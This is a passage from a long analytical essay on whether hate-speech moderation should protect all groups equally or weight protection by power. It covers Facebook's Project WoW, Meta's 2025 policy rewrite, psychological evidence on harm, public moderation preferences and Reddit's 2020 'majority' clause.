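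Other evidence supports the general pattern. During the June 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd, the three derogatory terms that Facebook's software removed most often were "white trash", a slur for gay people and "cracker", according to an internal chart described by Dwoskin and colleagues (2020). The software removed slurs for Black people, Jews and transgender people less often. "White trash" is an awkward example for critics of the software because it mocks white people for being poor. Someone who weighs power by class as well as race might want Facebook to remove it.

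So there is good evidence that the software removed far more insults to dominant groups than attacks on minorities, but not for the exact figure of 90 percent. The cause also matters for policy, because if the imbalance came from common phrases and untouchable slurs, better software could correct much of it without ranking any groups.

### The proposal to protect five groups first

The researchers nevertheless proposed ranking groups. In December 2019 they presented their findings to senior staff, including Monika Bickert and Joel Kaplan, Facebook's vice president for global public policy. They wanted the software to delete hate speech automatically only when it attacked Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people or multiracial people. They hoped to add other vulnerable groups after retraining the software.

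Under the proposal, Facebook would still have deleted direct threats of violence against anyone. Users could have reported any other attack, and moderators would have reviewed it under the existing written rule. Facebook would therefore have treated groups differently only in what its software deleted without a user report.

The proposal fit the survey fairly well because it made an exception for threats. Women, Mexicans and white people were not on the list of five, but the posts about them among the ten worst were all violent, so Facebook would probably still have deleted such posts.

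Kaplan and other leaders rejected the main changes in February 2020. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesperson, told Dwoskin and colleagues that Kaplan objected to the kinds of hate speech that the software would no longer delete. Three people familiar with the decision partly supported this account, saying leaders thought the plan protected too few groups and would expose the company to criticism, since it would end automatic deletion of comments against women and Mexicans.

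The other account is political. Two people familiar with the debate said executives feared that the system would favor some vulnerable groups. A document prepared for Kaplan warned that some "conservative partners" might resist because they saw hatred of transgender people as "an expression of opinion". Kaplan, a prominent Republican, was known inside the company for wanting Facebook to appear politically neutral.

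Stone said the full plan would have reduced automatic removal of contempt for multiracial people, but they were among the five groups the researchers wanted to protect. Both statements can be true only if the software would have deleted just the more severe attacks on those groups.

An executive can also have both motives, worrying about losing protection for women and about angering conservatives. The leaders' later decision helps somewhat in weighing the two. They approved a version of the plan that singled out three groups by name, which they should have rejected if they objected on principle to treating groups differently.

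### What Facebook adopted

Facebook announced the first phase to a small group of staff in October 2020. Engineers had marked contemptuous comments about "whites", "men" and "Americans" as "low-sensitivity", so the software no longer deleted them automatically. According to Dwoskin and colleagues, this meant about 10,000 fewer deletions a day. The company also scored different kinds of attack by how harmful people perceived them to be, and gave "gay people are disgusting" a higher priority than "men are pigs".

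The table compares this version with the one the leaders rejected. It assumes that the software recognizes the attack and that the post contains no slur the software may not delete. It leaves out multiracial people because accounts of their treatment conflict.

| Attack | Before WoW | Researchers' proposal | Version adopted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contempt for Black, Jewish, Muslim or LGBTQ people | Automatic deletion | Automatic deletion | Automatic deletion |
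| Contempt for women or Mexicans | Automatic deletion | Deletion only after a report | Automatic deletion |
| Contempt for white people, men or Americans | Automatic deletion | Deletion only after a report | Deletion only after a report |
| Direct threats against anyone | Automatic deletion | Automatic deletion | Automatic deletion |

A group that nobody thought to list kept automatic protection under the adopted version but would have lost it under the proposal. A short list of groups to move down is therefore safer for overlooked minorities than a short list of groups to move up. But it does less to direct the software toward the worst attacks, which was the project's purpose.

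The 10,000 deletions also cast doubt on a broad reading of the 90 percent figure. If they were 90 percent of the total, Facebook's software was deleting only about 11,000 hateful posts a day worldwide, which seems far too few for a service with more than two billion users. The categories don't match exactly, because the adopted change covered contempt, while the 90 percent also included disgust and statements of inferiority. Even so, the April 2020 document probably described only part of what Facebook removed, or the first phase changed only part of it.

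Arisha Hatch of the civil rights group Color of Change welcomed the project as enforcement that "takes power and historical dynamics into account". David Brody, of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, denied that the change unfairly favored Black users. He argued that the bias lay in Facebook's earlier software, which "disproportionately protected White users and exposed Black users".

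Brody judged neutrality by results, while a supporter of symmetry would usually judge it by whether the software treats similar sentences alike. By that standard, the 2020 change clearly departed from neutrality, because the software now treated two equally contemptuous sentences differently.

Facebook answered that it had not changed the rule. It told Fox Business that it would continue to review reported posts and remove all hate speech that violated its policies (*Facebook ditches racially neutral approach to policing hate speech*).

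In practice, a report of "men are pigs" may not have reached a moderator. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), published two months before the first phase, says that staff would become less likely to review reports of lower-severity posts that few people were seeing. Facebook didn't say whether posts marked "low-sensitivity" counted as lower severity. If they did, a little-seen insult to men could have stayed up even after a report, and the equal rule would have protected men less than it appeared to.

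The project's secrecy was a more serious defect. Stanford had given students the comments explaining whom its code would mainly protect, but Facebook's users learned about the ranking from a newspaper. The company did not even share WoW's findings with the civil rights auditors it had hired. Laura Murphy, who led the audit, told Dwoskin and colleagues that Facebook had said it did not record which groups hate speech targeted. Users who read only the published policy could not have predicted how Facebook would handle "men are pigs". Publishing the ranking would have fixed this, but it would also have invited the political fight that executives seem to have feared.

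### The rewrite of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, renamed its "hate speech" policy "hateful conduct" and greatly widened what users could post (Schneider, 2025, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*). Kaplan said the company was dropping restrictions on immigration, gender identity and gender because these were frequent subjects of political debate. In a statement quoted by The Intercept, he said it was not right that people could say things on television or in Congress but not on Meta's platforms.

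Many of the deletions affect every group equally. Meta removed its bans on expressions of hatred, such as "I despise", and expressions of dismissal, such as "I don't like". Its leaked training material gives "I don't care for white people" as an example of what users may now post, and nothing in the new text forbids the same sentence about Black people.

In 2020, under Project WoW, Facebook set its software to ignore contempt for three groups, though its written policy still banned it. Meta superseded part of that project in 2025 by lifting much of the ban for all groups, so users could express hatred of men or of women without breaking the rule. The policy again treated these statements symmetrically, but only because every group had lost protection from them.

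Meta also relaxed its rules on comparing groups. According to the training material, users may write that "Black people are superior to all others" or that Jews are "greedier" than Christians. They may not write that white people are more intelligent than Black people, unless they offer some support for the claim. This restriction applies to comparisons of intelligence, regardless of which race is said to be more intelligent.

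"Men are trash," the sentence that had caused Facebook so much trouble, probably still breaks the rules. In 2019 Facebook treated it as a dehumanizing Tier 1 attack. The leaked material moves comparisons to filth down to the category of insults, which Meta still forbids against groups with full protection, so the sentence now seems to be a Tier 2 violation. "Men are pigs" presumably remains in Tier 1, because the policy still forbids comparing people to animals that a culture regards as inferior.

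Other changes weaken protection for particular traits. Meta lets users call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, and argue that one gender should not work in the military, the police or teaching. Users may say the same about gay people if they base the argument on religious beliefs. Meta also deleted its explicit bans on calling women household objects and calling transgender people "it", and removed a common slur for transgender people from its list of forbidden words.

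Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies content moderation, told The Intercept that it was "a farce and a lie" to call the new rules more neutral than the old ones. She thought Meta was pandering to one political party. Her criticism is about which topics Meta chose for exceptions, and the wording of those exceptions does not resolve it. For example, an exception for insults based on sexual orientation covers straight people as well as gay people, but few users are likely to call anyone mentally ill for being straight.

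In April 2025 the Oversight Board criticized Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and asked it to assess their possible adverse effects, according to Reuters' *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). In the same set of decisions, the Board allowed two posts about transgender people to stay up but told Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy, as PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025) reported. The word was still there in late November 2026, along with the other exceptions from January 2025.

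### Whether Meta's current text is symmetric

Meta's current policy is mostly symmetric within each protected characteristic. It forbids the same insults against white and Black people, men and women, and Christians and Muslims. Its text neither excludes majorities nor repeats WoW's special treatment of white people, men and Americans.

The policy is not symmetric between characteristics, because it makes exceptions for gender and sexual orientation and gives immigrants weaker protection. These gaps conflict with the power-asymmetric approach, which gives less powerful groups more protection.

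The ban on harmful stereotypes is still the part of Meta's policy that most clearly takes history into account. Meta used to list comparisons of Black people to farm equipment alongside comparisons of women to household objects. In 2025 it moved the example about Black people into the section on historical stereotypes and dropped the one about women. The written policy thus still took history into account for race, religion and caste, but less so for sex.

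Meta's definition of a slur is close to Grey's. It covers words that create "an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation", often because of their connection to historical discrimination, oppression and violence. Because of the word "often", a term without that history can still count as a slur, which Grey's reading of the Stanford code did not allow. Whether Meta now protects white people from a word like "cracker" depends on its list of designated slurs, which the policy does not include. Meta can therefore treat groups more equally or less equally by editing that list, without changing the published rule.

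### Reports in place of automatic removal

Ranking groups also matters less now because Meta has limited automatic removal to the violations it considers most severe. Before January 2025, its systems searched for and deleted hateful posts. They can still detect such posts, but removal now depends on reports from users or requests from "Trusted Partners", outside organizations with a special channel to the company. Meta explained this to the Oversight Board for *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026). The change applies worldwide, although Meta may still search for and delete hateful posts in countries in crisis.

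For most countries this largely removes the advantage that WoW gave some groups in automatic deletion. "Men are trash" and "women are trash" now both stay up until someone reports them. In 2019 users' reports of the most harmful content mainly concerned four minority groups, while the software mostly found insults to white people and men. If users still report in the same way, relying on their reports should raise the share of removals that protect those minorities, even though the total may fall.

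But a report does not guarantee action. In May 2025 a Facebook user in Brazil posted a film clip that compared Black football players to a monkey, with a monkey emoji as the caption. An Instagram user, commenting on an Irish video against racism, looked forward to "glorious fun" in the street with people the comment represented as monkeys. Twelve people reported the Brazilian post and 62 reported the Irish comment. Meta did not prioritize the reports for human review, and when the users appealed, its reviewers left both the post and the comment up.

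Meta's policy lists comparing Black people to apes as an example of a Tier 1 attack, the most serious kind. The company removed the posts only after the Board had chosen the cases, and the Board ruled in February 2026 that both had broken the rule. The cases show that a post can make a Tier 1 attack on a marginalized group, attract dozens of complaints and still stay up. They can't be used to estimate how often Meta makes this error, because the Board looks for difficult or mistaken decisions.

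Meta has added large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to its review process. They mainly recheck posts that another system has already flagged for removal, so they can prevent wrongful removals but are unlikely to catch hateful posts that other checks missed. Meta did not use them in either emoji case.

In March 2026 Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was beginning to deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement, and that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Most content breaks no rule and nobody tries to remove it, so this figure reveals little about what share of removals were mistakes. With hundreds of billions of posts and comments in a quarter, even a rate somewhat below 0.1 percent could mean more than 100 million wrongful removals. Meta's summary does not break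 these down by the group that the removed posts were about, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether equal wording leads to equal treatment.

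## Does the same insult do more harm to some groups than to others?

Most arguments for giving less powerful groups more protection rest partly on the factual claim that the same words do more damage to a subordinated group than to a dominant one. An insult might hurt members of the subordinated group more, add to more past abuse, or do more to encourage other people to discriminate against them or attack them. Onlookers may also judge an insult to one group worse than an insult to another, but their opinions are only indirect evidence of harm.

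### Hurt to the person insulted

Psychologists have mostly studied discrimination in general, of which insults are only a part. *The consequences of perceived discrimination for psychological well-being* (Schmitt and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis, combined 328 results from earlier studies of more than 144,000 people, who had reported how much discrimination they perceived and how they felt. The correlation between perceived discrimination and well-being was −.24 in disadvantaged groups and −.10 in advantaged groups. Squaring these correlations shows that perceived discrimination is associated with about 6 percent of the variation in well-being in disadvantaged groups and 1 percent in advantaged ones.

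These correlations don't measure the effect of an insult, since people who report a lot of discrimination may also have lost jobs or homes because of it, and unhappy people may notice slights more readily. In studies that followed people over time and allowed for their earlier well-being, the correlation for all groups together weakened from −.23 to −.15. The review *Understanding how discrimination can affect health* describes a similar pattern for racial discrimination, with weaker links in longitudinal studies and in representative samples.

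Experiments avoid much of this problem. Emmer, Dorn and Mata (2024) pooled 73 studies with 12,097 participants in *The Immediate Effect of Discrimination on Mental Health*. Researchers had randomly assigned some participants to experience, remember or read about discrimination, then measured everyone's mood, self-esteem or distress. Discrimination worsened these outcomes by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, usually considered a small to moderate effect. The effect was 0.34 when the discrimination targeted a marginalized group the participants belonged to, and 0.16 in the other samples.

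The effect of discrimination was about twice as large for marginalized people, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .060). When Emmer and colleagues analyzed the samples of non-marginalized people separately, they could not confirm that discrimination had hurt them. This is only weak evidence that it did not, because those samples made up only about a quarter of the total.

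The category is also a poor stand-in for white people or men. It included students treated unfairly because of their field of study, which probably matters less to most people than their race or sex. Including them could make the gap look too large. The category also included mixed samples, such as men and women together in a study of sexism. The women in those samples could make the gap look too small.

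Emmer and colleagues expected discrimination to hurt women more than men, but the proportion of women in a sample made no clear difference. They combined racism, ageism and other kinds of discrimination in the analysis, so they did not test whether "men are trash" hurts men as much as "women are trash" hurts women.

A company that ranked groups by how much discrimination hurts them might not put race and sex at the top. In the correlational studies that Schmitt and colleagues pooled, the link between discrimination and well-being was strongest for physical disability (−.41), followed by HIV status (−.33), mental illness (−.31), and sexual orientation and weight (−.28 each). Weight is not on Meta's list of protected characteristics. The link was weakest for racism (−.21) and sexism (−.18), although most of the debate about punching up concerns race and sex.

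### Accumulated exposure

The experiments better support the idea that insults do more harm when they are part of a pattern. Emmer and colleagues compared studies of single incidents with studies that led participants to think of discrimination against their group as pervasive, or recurring over time and in many settings. Single incidents worsened mental health by 0.25 standard deviations and pervasive discrimination by 0.55, a statistically significant difference.

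The contrast was sharper for self-esteem and similar feelings about oneself, which single incidents barely affected (0.05) but pervasive discrimination worsened by 0.47. One possible reason is that a person can blame a single slight on a bigot, but finds it harder to dismiss the same message when it comes from many people. Single incidents mainly made people angry or distressed.

This fits Waldron's comparison of hate speech to a slow-acting poison, and Grey's example of twenty students who each use the same slur once. It supports unequal protection if some groups face far more of this treatment than others. Members of high-status groups can feel like targets too, but psychologists generally expect their experiences to be rarer, milder and limited to fewer settings. Emmer and colleagues cite a study in which Black American adolescents reported an average of more than five incidents of racial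 discrimination a day. Pradel and colleagues note in *Toxic speech and limited demand for content moderation on social media* that about four in ten Americans have experienced online harassment, and that other survey evidence suggests such harms fall disproportionately on more vulnerable people.

Insults to men and white people were very common on Facebook, so exposure on social media does not always follow the same pattern. If only the number of hostile posts mattered, men would sometimes have the stronger claim to protection.

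Supporters of weighting can reply that a man who reads "men are trash" every morning may still be treated with respect at work, at the bank and by the police. The insults are frequent but not pervasive in the psychologists' sense. This is plausible, though the experiments did not test it with online insults.

A moderator, however, decides about one post at a time, and so needs to know how much harm one more insult adds. The experiments compared a widespread pattern with a single incident, not the hundredth insult with the first. Past abuse may make people more alert to the next slight, or it may teach them to cope with it. Emmer and colleagues expected younger people to suffer more, partly because older people have had longer to learn to cope, but found no effect of age. This evidence doesn't show whether each further insult hurts more or less than the one before.

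### Discrimination and violence

Insults can also do harm by changing how other people treat the target. *The influence of target group status on the perception of the offensiveness of group-based slurs* (Henry, Butler and Brandt, 2014) describes several earlier experiments on this. In one, participants rated a hypothetical Black trial lawyer more negatively after someone directed harsh racial slurs at him. Later research suggested that this may happen only among people already prejudiced against Black people.

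If slurs work mainly by activating existing prejudice, they should do more damage to groups that many people already despise. This is close to McGowan's view that a racist remark draws on norms that already rank one race below another. But in another set of experiments, slurs against invented groups made participants want to exclude those groups and keep a greater distance from them, even though nobody could already have been prejudiced against them. So a slur can do some damage without a history of oppression, though such a history may make it more powerful.

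Members of a smaller group are also more exposed to hostility, even if insults change everyone's attitudes equally. If online abuse turned 5 percent of each group against the other in a town with 900 white residents and 100 Black residents, the Black residents would face 45 hostile white neighbors, almost one for every two of them. The white residents would face five hostile Black neighbors, or one for every 180.

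This is a good argument for extra protection for small minorities, and it requires no judgment about history or power. However, it doesn't apply to women, because there are about as many women as men. It would also apply to a small, wealthy elite, which most supporters of weighting don't intend.

Hate-crime statistics provide some evidence of who is in physical danger. The FBI's annual counts regularly include more anti-Black than anti-white incidents, even though there are many more white Americans, so the risk per person is far higher for Black Americans. The counts are incomplete because police forces take part voluntarily and many victims never go to the police. If Black victims are less willing than white victims to report a crime, the counts understate the gap.

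Even perfect hate-crime figures would count only crimes, not the speech that came before them. A high rate of attacks on a group is a strong reason to worry about calls for violence against it, but does not show that insults caused the attacks. *Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that dehumanization is strongly correlated with violent inclinations. This could be because dehumanizing language makes people more violent or because violent people are more inclined to use it. Neither the hate-crime counts nor this correlation can show how much violence a platform would prevent by deleting "white people are stupid" or the same sentence about Black people.

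### What onlookers find offensive

The evidence is clearer that onlookers consider insults to low-status groups worse. Henry and colleagues asked 214 students at an American university to think of the most offensive word they knew for each of 15 groups, including men, women, white people, Black people, and gay and straight people. The students then rated how offensive each word was and how much status each group had. About 86 percent tended to rate words as more offensive when they considered the group lower in status.

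This result could have come entirely from the history of particular words, so the researchers invented a slur for their second study. Students read about an office where a payroll employee called a "creative developer" a "Crappo", a blend of "creative" and "poser". Some students read that creative developers were well paid and influential, and others that they were poorly paid and had little influence. Students rated the word's offensiveness an average of 7.4 out of 9 when the developers had low status and 6.5 when they had high status. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 6.4 and 5.9.

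The invented slur had no history, so the target's low status alone made it seem more offensive. This supports the view that moderators should consider present power. But the differences were small, and students still found the word fairly offensive when its target was well paid and influential.

The repeat study also varied the status of the person using the slur, which had no effect. This fits poorly with the slogan about punching up, but is less of a problem for a platform that considers only the target. Henry and colleagues caution that the speaker's group may matter more outside the laboratory, where high-status groups have often oppressed the people they insult.

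The speaker's membership of the target group is distinct from the speaker's status. In the two studies of *Whose Words Hurt?*, lay people judged the offensiveness of statements that appeared merely to describe a group. Both conservatives' and progressives' judgments depended partly on whether the speaker belonged to that group. Yet participants who were asked about their principles, or who judged two contrasting cases together, tended to deny that the speaker's identity mattered. Most said the speaker's intent was what mattered.

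The swap test also asks people to compare two cases side by side, so this finding suggests that they may give equal verdicts because they want to be consistent, while still judging single posts differently. Supporters of symmetry could say that the comparison corrects a bias, while supporters of weighting could say that it makes people ignore something they were right to notice. The study varied the speaker, not the target, so it is more relevant to the exception for reclaimed slurs than to "men are trash".

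Onlookers' opinions are a risky guide to harm. In the "Crappo" experiments, students found the slur worse when its target had low status because they expected him to be more upset. The students may have been right, but the experiments did not measure any real target's reaction. Henry and colleagues limit their conclusions to societies that value equality. They point out that Jews in Nazi Germany probably found insults to Jews extremely offensive, but the wider society would not have recognized this. A rule based on what onlookers find offensive could therefore fail to protect a group when it most needs protection.

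### What people would remove

The posts in Facebook's user survey differed in both wording and target, but experiments can separate the effects of the two. Solomon and colleagues ran such an experiment in December 2023 with 3,357 Americans, matched by quota to the national population. Each participant read descriptions of four users' posts and decided what to do about them as if in charge of the platform. The researchers randomly varied the target, the severity of the language, and the party and occupation of the person posting.

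Participants removed 60.4 percent of the posts about Black people, 58.6 percent of those about Jews, 54.8 percent of those about Palestinians and 54.6 percent of those about white people. The gap between posts about Black people and posts about white people was about six percentage points, while the rates for Palestinians and white people were nearly the same. These averages cover everything from criticism to incitement to violence, so they don't measure the gap for an ordinary insult.

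Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed about which groups to prioritize. Both were more likely to remove posts about Black people and Jews than posts about white people, and only Democrats gave Palestinians priority over white people. The parties disagreed much more about how much to remove, with Democrats removing more posts of almost every kind, including posts about white people.

Democrats overestimated how often Republicans would remove anti-white posts, and Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would. These misjudgments may help explain why the subject is so heated. A company that openly excluded white people from its hate-speech protections would probably strengthen Republicans' mistaken belief that Democrats do not care about such posts, even though most Democrats would not have chosen the exclusion.

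Dolan (2024) notes in *Democrats and Republicans may agree more on hate speech than you think* that the experiment did not cover women, Latinos, Asian Americans or LGBTQ people. It also took place soon after the war between Israel and Hamas began, which may have affected answers about Jews and Palestinians.

The most relevant experiment on insults against men is by Jesper Rasmussen, who surveyed about 1,500 people in Denmark and about 1,500 in the United States in February 2021 for a dissertation on online political hostility. The posts in his survey ranged from calling people idiots to saying they deserved a bullet, and their targets included men, women, white people and Black people. The Danish version used Danes and immigrants instead of white and Black people. Participants said whether each post should be illegal.

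In both Denmark and the United States, support for banning speech depended far more on its severity than on its target, although Danish law restricts degrading speech about race and religion and American law generally does not. Americans were somewhat more willing to ban hostility toward Black people, Muslims and Christians than hostility toward Democrats. People on the left wanted slightly more protection for certain minorities, while people on the right did not. Rasmussen does not report a drop in support when the target was male. But he asked about the law, and people who would not ban insults to either men or women might still want a platform to treat those insults differently.

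In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post that called for punishing "those filthy animals". They varied only the target, whom they described as differing from the attacker in ethnicity or skin color, in gender, or in sexual orientation. Support for deleting the post or suspending the account was 74.2 percent for ethnicity, 71.9 percent for sexual orientation and 69.2 percent for gender. In the United States the range was wider, from about 48 percent for gender to about 60 percent for ethnicity.

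This experiment compares protected characteristics, not dominant and marginalized groups, so participants could have imagined a white or Black victim, and a man or a woman. The results give some support to punishing attacks on gender less harshly than attacks on race, an option Facebook's staff considered in 2018. But the discrimination experiments that Emmer and colleagues pooled found almost the same average effect for racism (0.32) as for sexism (0.30). The public may therefore take attacks based on gender less seriously than their effects warrant.

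Severity usually matters much more than any of these differences between targets. For *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (2025), Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues showed 2,622 Germans and Americans more than 20,000 invented posts modeled on real cases. People were 55 percentage points more likely to recommend that the platform act against extremely violent posts than against moderately discriminatory ones, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs.

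| Comparison | Place | Difference in support for action |
|---|---|---|
| Black target instead of white | United States | 6 points |
| Jewish target instead of white | United States | 4 points |
| Palestinian target instead of white | United States | Under 1 point |
| Attack on ethnicity instead of gender | Ten countries | 5 points |
| Attack on ethnicity instead of gender | United States | 12 to 13 points |
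| Extreme violence instead of moderate discrimination | Germany and United States | 55 points |

The studies used different posts and questions, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the last figure is much larger than the others, which suggests that a policy with severity tiers already captures most of what the public cares about.

Some experiments find that the target matters more. In two US experiments, with 5,130 and 3,734 participants, Pradel and colleagues found that threats against LGBTQ people produced more support for moderation than similar threats against other groups, although demand for removal was limited overall. Munzert and colleagues found that Americans were more tolerant of hateful posts by people who shared their ideology and more protective when their own side was the target. Solomon and colleagues did not find a bias toward posters from the participant's own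 party. If a platform let users vote on each post, they might therefore judge violence reasonably but let partisanship influence their votes on political insults.

### From an average difference to a rule

If the gap that Emmer and colleagues found is real, an insult hurts marginalized people 0.18 standard deviations more on average. The experiments did not measure how much individual reactions vary, but if they vary by one standard deviation within each group, the two groups overlap heavily. A randomly chosen marginalized person would be hurt more than a randomly chosen member of the other group about 55 times in 100, so guessing from group alone which of two people was hurt more would be only slightly better than chance.

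Supporters of symmetry will see this as a reason to treat individuals the same regardless of their group. They can add that the gap is statistically uncertain, and that most Americans in Solomon and colleagues' experiment would remove posts about white people too. In their view, a company that wants to prevent hurt should consider a post's content and how often its target is abused, because both are more informative than the target's race.

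Supporters of weighting will reply that a platform sets rules for millions of posts, so it should judge by average harm. A small difference per post can add up to a large one in total. Symmetric policies rely on averages too. They protect religion but not hair color because attacks on religion are usually more harmful, even though a bullied red-haired child may suffer more than a confident Christian adult.

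I think the reply about averages is right, but it justifies less than its supporters often want. If attacks on one group do somewhat more harm on average, a company with limited staff has a good reason to look for those attacks first. To leave another group out of the rule altogether, the company would need to show that insults to that group do too little harm to be worth removing. The estimate of 0.16 for people who were not marginalized is too uncertain to show this, or to show that removing such insults is worth the restriction on free speech.

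Gelber and others who think that hate speech harms people by ranking them as inferior could accept all of these figures without changing their minds. On their view, a sentence can subordinate a woman who laughs it off but not a man who cries over it. Measurements of distress can neither support nor refute that claim, because it depends on which groups a society actually ranks below others.

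## Can a rule-maker say which groups hold power?

Even if insults do more harm to marginalized groups on average, a company can act on that only after deciding which groups are marginalized. Facebook declined to try, partly because the answer varies by country. Reddit tried in the summer of 2020 and gave up within about two days.

### Reddit's "majority" clause

On 29 June 2020, Reddit announced a new content policy and banned about 2,000 subreddits, including a large forum for supporters of President Trump, according to Vanian's *Reddit bans r/The_Donald as it updates its policies about hate speech* (2020). Reddit's chief executive admitted that the site's rules on hate speech had been "implicit" until then. The new policy's first rule banned users and communities that "promote hate based on identity or vulnerability".

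A help page explained whom this rule protected, and Why Evolution Is True's *Reddit bans "hate speech" but only against certain groups* (2020) copied its original text. The page first listed "marginalized or vulnerable groups", including groups based on race, color, religion, gender, disability and several other traits. It then said the rule did not protect "groups of people who are in the majority".

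The list of traits on its own would cover everybody, but the majority clause excluded some people without naming them. Reddit also did not say which population to use when deciding who was in the majority. Women slightly outnumber men in the United States, but men outnumbered women among Reddit's American users, so a moderator could have treated either sex as the majority.

Users and researchers soon pointed out a deeper problem, which the Stanford Internet Observatory recorded. In some countries, a religious or ethnic minority rules the majority, as white South Africans did under apartheid. Reddit's clause would have protected white people from hate speech there but not the Black majority.

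By Wednesday 1 July Reddit had replaced the clause with a statement that the rule did not protect people who promote hate or "try to hide their hate in bad faith claims of discrimination". According to Gigafact's *Did Reddit revise its hate speech policies* (2020), the company said it had made the change "after digesting feedback", and several right-wing sites had reported on the original wording. Reddit did not explain whether it thought the clause was unfair to white people or just badly drafted.

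Moderators now had to judge motives instead of working out who was in the majority. If a user complains about racism against white people, a moderator has to decide whether the complaint is sincere, which may be no easier.

Reddit has kept the rest of the policy. The Future of Free Speech found no further change by July 2023. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report*, filed with California's attorney general for the last quarter of 2023, gives the same definition of protected groups. In 2026 Reddit added examples to its help pages but said that the substance of its policies "remains the same".

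The current rule is therefore ambiguous about "men are trash". The list of protected traits includes gender, which suggests that the post breaks the rule. But Reddit introduces the rule by describing the site as a place "not for attacking marginalized or vulnerable groups", which suggests that the post is allowed. Although Reddit dropped its statement about which groups the rule doesn't protect, its long-standing examples of violations, such as a post describing a racial minority as subhuman, still concern marginalized groups.

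Reddit's volunteer moderators write extra rules for their own subreddits, so they can reach different conclusions about which groups hold power. They and their automated tools removed more than 81 million posts and comments in the second half of 2025, some merely for being off topic.

### Groups that are hard to place

Reddit could have avoided the arithmetical problem by writing "dominant" instead of "in the majority". But it would then have needed a way to tell which groups were dominant, and the usual signs of power often conflict.

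| Group | Reasons to call it dominant | Reasons to call it marginalized |
|---|---|---|
| Women | A majority in most countries | Less political and economic power than men; a long history of legal subordination |
| Jews in the United States | High average income and education | A small minority with a long history of persecution; still a frequent target of hate crimes |
| White South Africans | High average wealth; ruled the country under apartheid | Fewer than one in ten of the population; have not controlled the national government since 1994 |
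| Hindus | About four in five people in India | A small minority in Pakistan |
| Russian Orthodox Christians | Their church has close ties to the Russian state | Severe persecution under Soviet rule |

Women are the easiest group in the table to place, since a policymaker only has to disregard the group's size. Jews are harder to place because a rule based on present power could leave them out, as Ungar-Sargon warned. Giving history more weight would include them, but it would also help Russian Orthodox Christians, whom the Soviet state persecuted within living memory.

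Lawmakers can also leave a group out by accident, without deciding that it needs less protection. *The "Who?" Question in the Hate Speech Debate* (Brown, 2016, part 1 of 2) describes how this happened in England. Parliament banned stirring up racial hatred in 1965, and courts later treated Jews as a racial or ethnic group but Muslims as followers of a religion. In 2003 a court convicted a Muslim cleric of stirring up hatred against Jews, but no court could have convicted a rabbi of doing the same to Muslims. The government first tried to close the gap in 2001, and Parliament did so in 2006.

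Even informed guesses about a group's security can be wrong. Laura Leets, an American researcher, expected Jews to respond more assertively to hate speech than gay people did, because she thought Jews had a more secure place in society. The second part of Brown's *The “Who?” Question in the Hate Speech Debate* (2017) reports that she found no significant difference. If she had been right, a policymaker might have concluded that Jews needed less protection because they could answer back.

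Religions are hard to classify by power because many are powerful in one place and weak in another. Where a religion is powerful, a state can use hate-speech law to punish its critics. A Russian activist named Yefimov published an article calling the Russian Orthodox Church "also a party in power" and accusing it of raking in money, according to Law & Religion UK's *Criticising religion and freedom of speech and association* (2021). Prosecutors charged him with hate speech, and the authorities put him on a list of terrorists and extremists. In *Yefimov and Youth Human Rights Group v. Russia* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his freedom of expression.

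Russian officials were more lenient about a verbal attack on a small religion. In 2008 an Orthodox clergyman called the Krishna Society "demonically oriented", and the media regulator told the society that the regulator's experts had found no religious hatred in the remark, according to a European Court of Human Rights judgment. Russia's law against incitement protects people of every religion, so the difference came from how officials applied it.

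Supporters of weighting by power can use these cases to argue that neutral wording doesn't stop officials from favoring the dominant church. A law that didn't protect dominant religions would have given Yefimov a defense. But the same officials would have decided which religions were dominant, and they could have declared that the Orthodox Church wasn't, because it was still recovering from Soviet persecution.

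Many people also belong to both a dominant group and a marginalized one, such as a white gay man, or a Black man if the policy treats men as dominant. As with the poor white factory worker, a moderator can often ask which trait the insult targets, but this works less well when an insult combines the traits. "Karen" is a mocking name for an entitled white woman. Defenders say it targets white privilege, while critics say people use it to silence women.

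Sometimes each side believes it is the weaker one. Brown imagines a speaker who urges women to hate trans women, on the grounds that trans women are in the vanguard of male dominance. She thinks she is punching up at men, but most people who weight protection by power would say she is punching down at a small and vulnerable minority. The usual lists of protected groups include both sexes and both gender identities, so a symmetric rule could forbid the incitement without deciding who is right about power.

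### Local judgments, published criteria and lists

Defenders of weighting can answer these difficulties in several ways, such as by assessing power country by country. This approach follows from Gelber's view that hate speech depends on the hierarchy of the society where people speak. A company would then protect Hindus in Pakistan but not in India.

Posts cross borders, however. Suppose a user in Pakistan insults Hindus, and people in Pakistan and India read the post. Hindus are a small minority if the company goes by the author's country, but may be a large majority if it goes by where most readers live. The company could hide the post only in Pakistan, though Bickert objected to splitting conversations like this. Or it could remove a post everywhere if the target is marginalized in any country where people can see it. That rule would be simple, but almost every large religion is a minority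 somewhere, so the policy would be close to symmetric for religion. It could still leave men unprotected.

Another answer is to publish the criteria. Users could then see why a company classed a group as marginalized and argue that it was mistaken. Brown offers a useful standard for such arguments, which he calls higher-order consistency. If a lawmaker gives a reason for protecting one group, that reason should count for every other group to which it applies. A company that protects Jews because of past persecution would have to explain why it didn't protect Roma for the same reason.

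Two careful people could apply the same published criteria and disagree, because publishing criteria doesn't determine how much each one counts. White South Africans, for example, are a small minority, which counts in favor of protection, but they have high average wealth and were not the victims of apartheid, which count against it.

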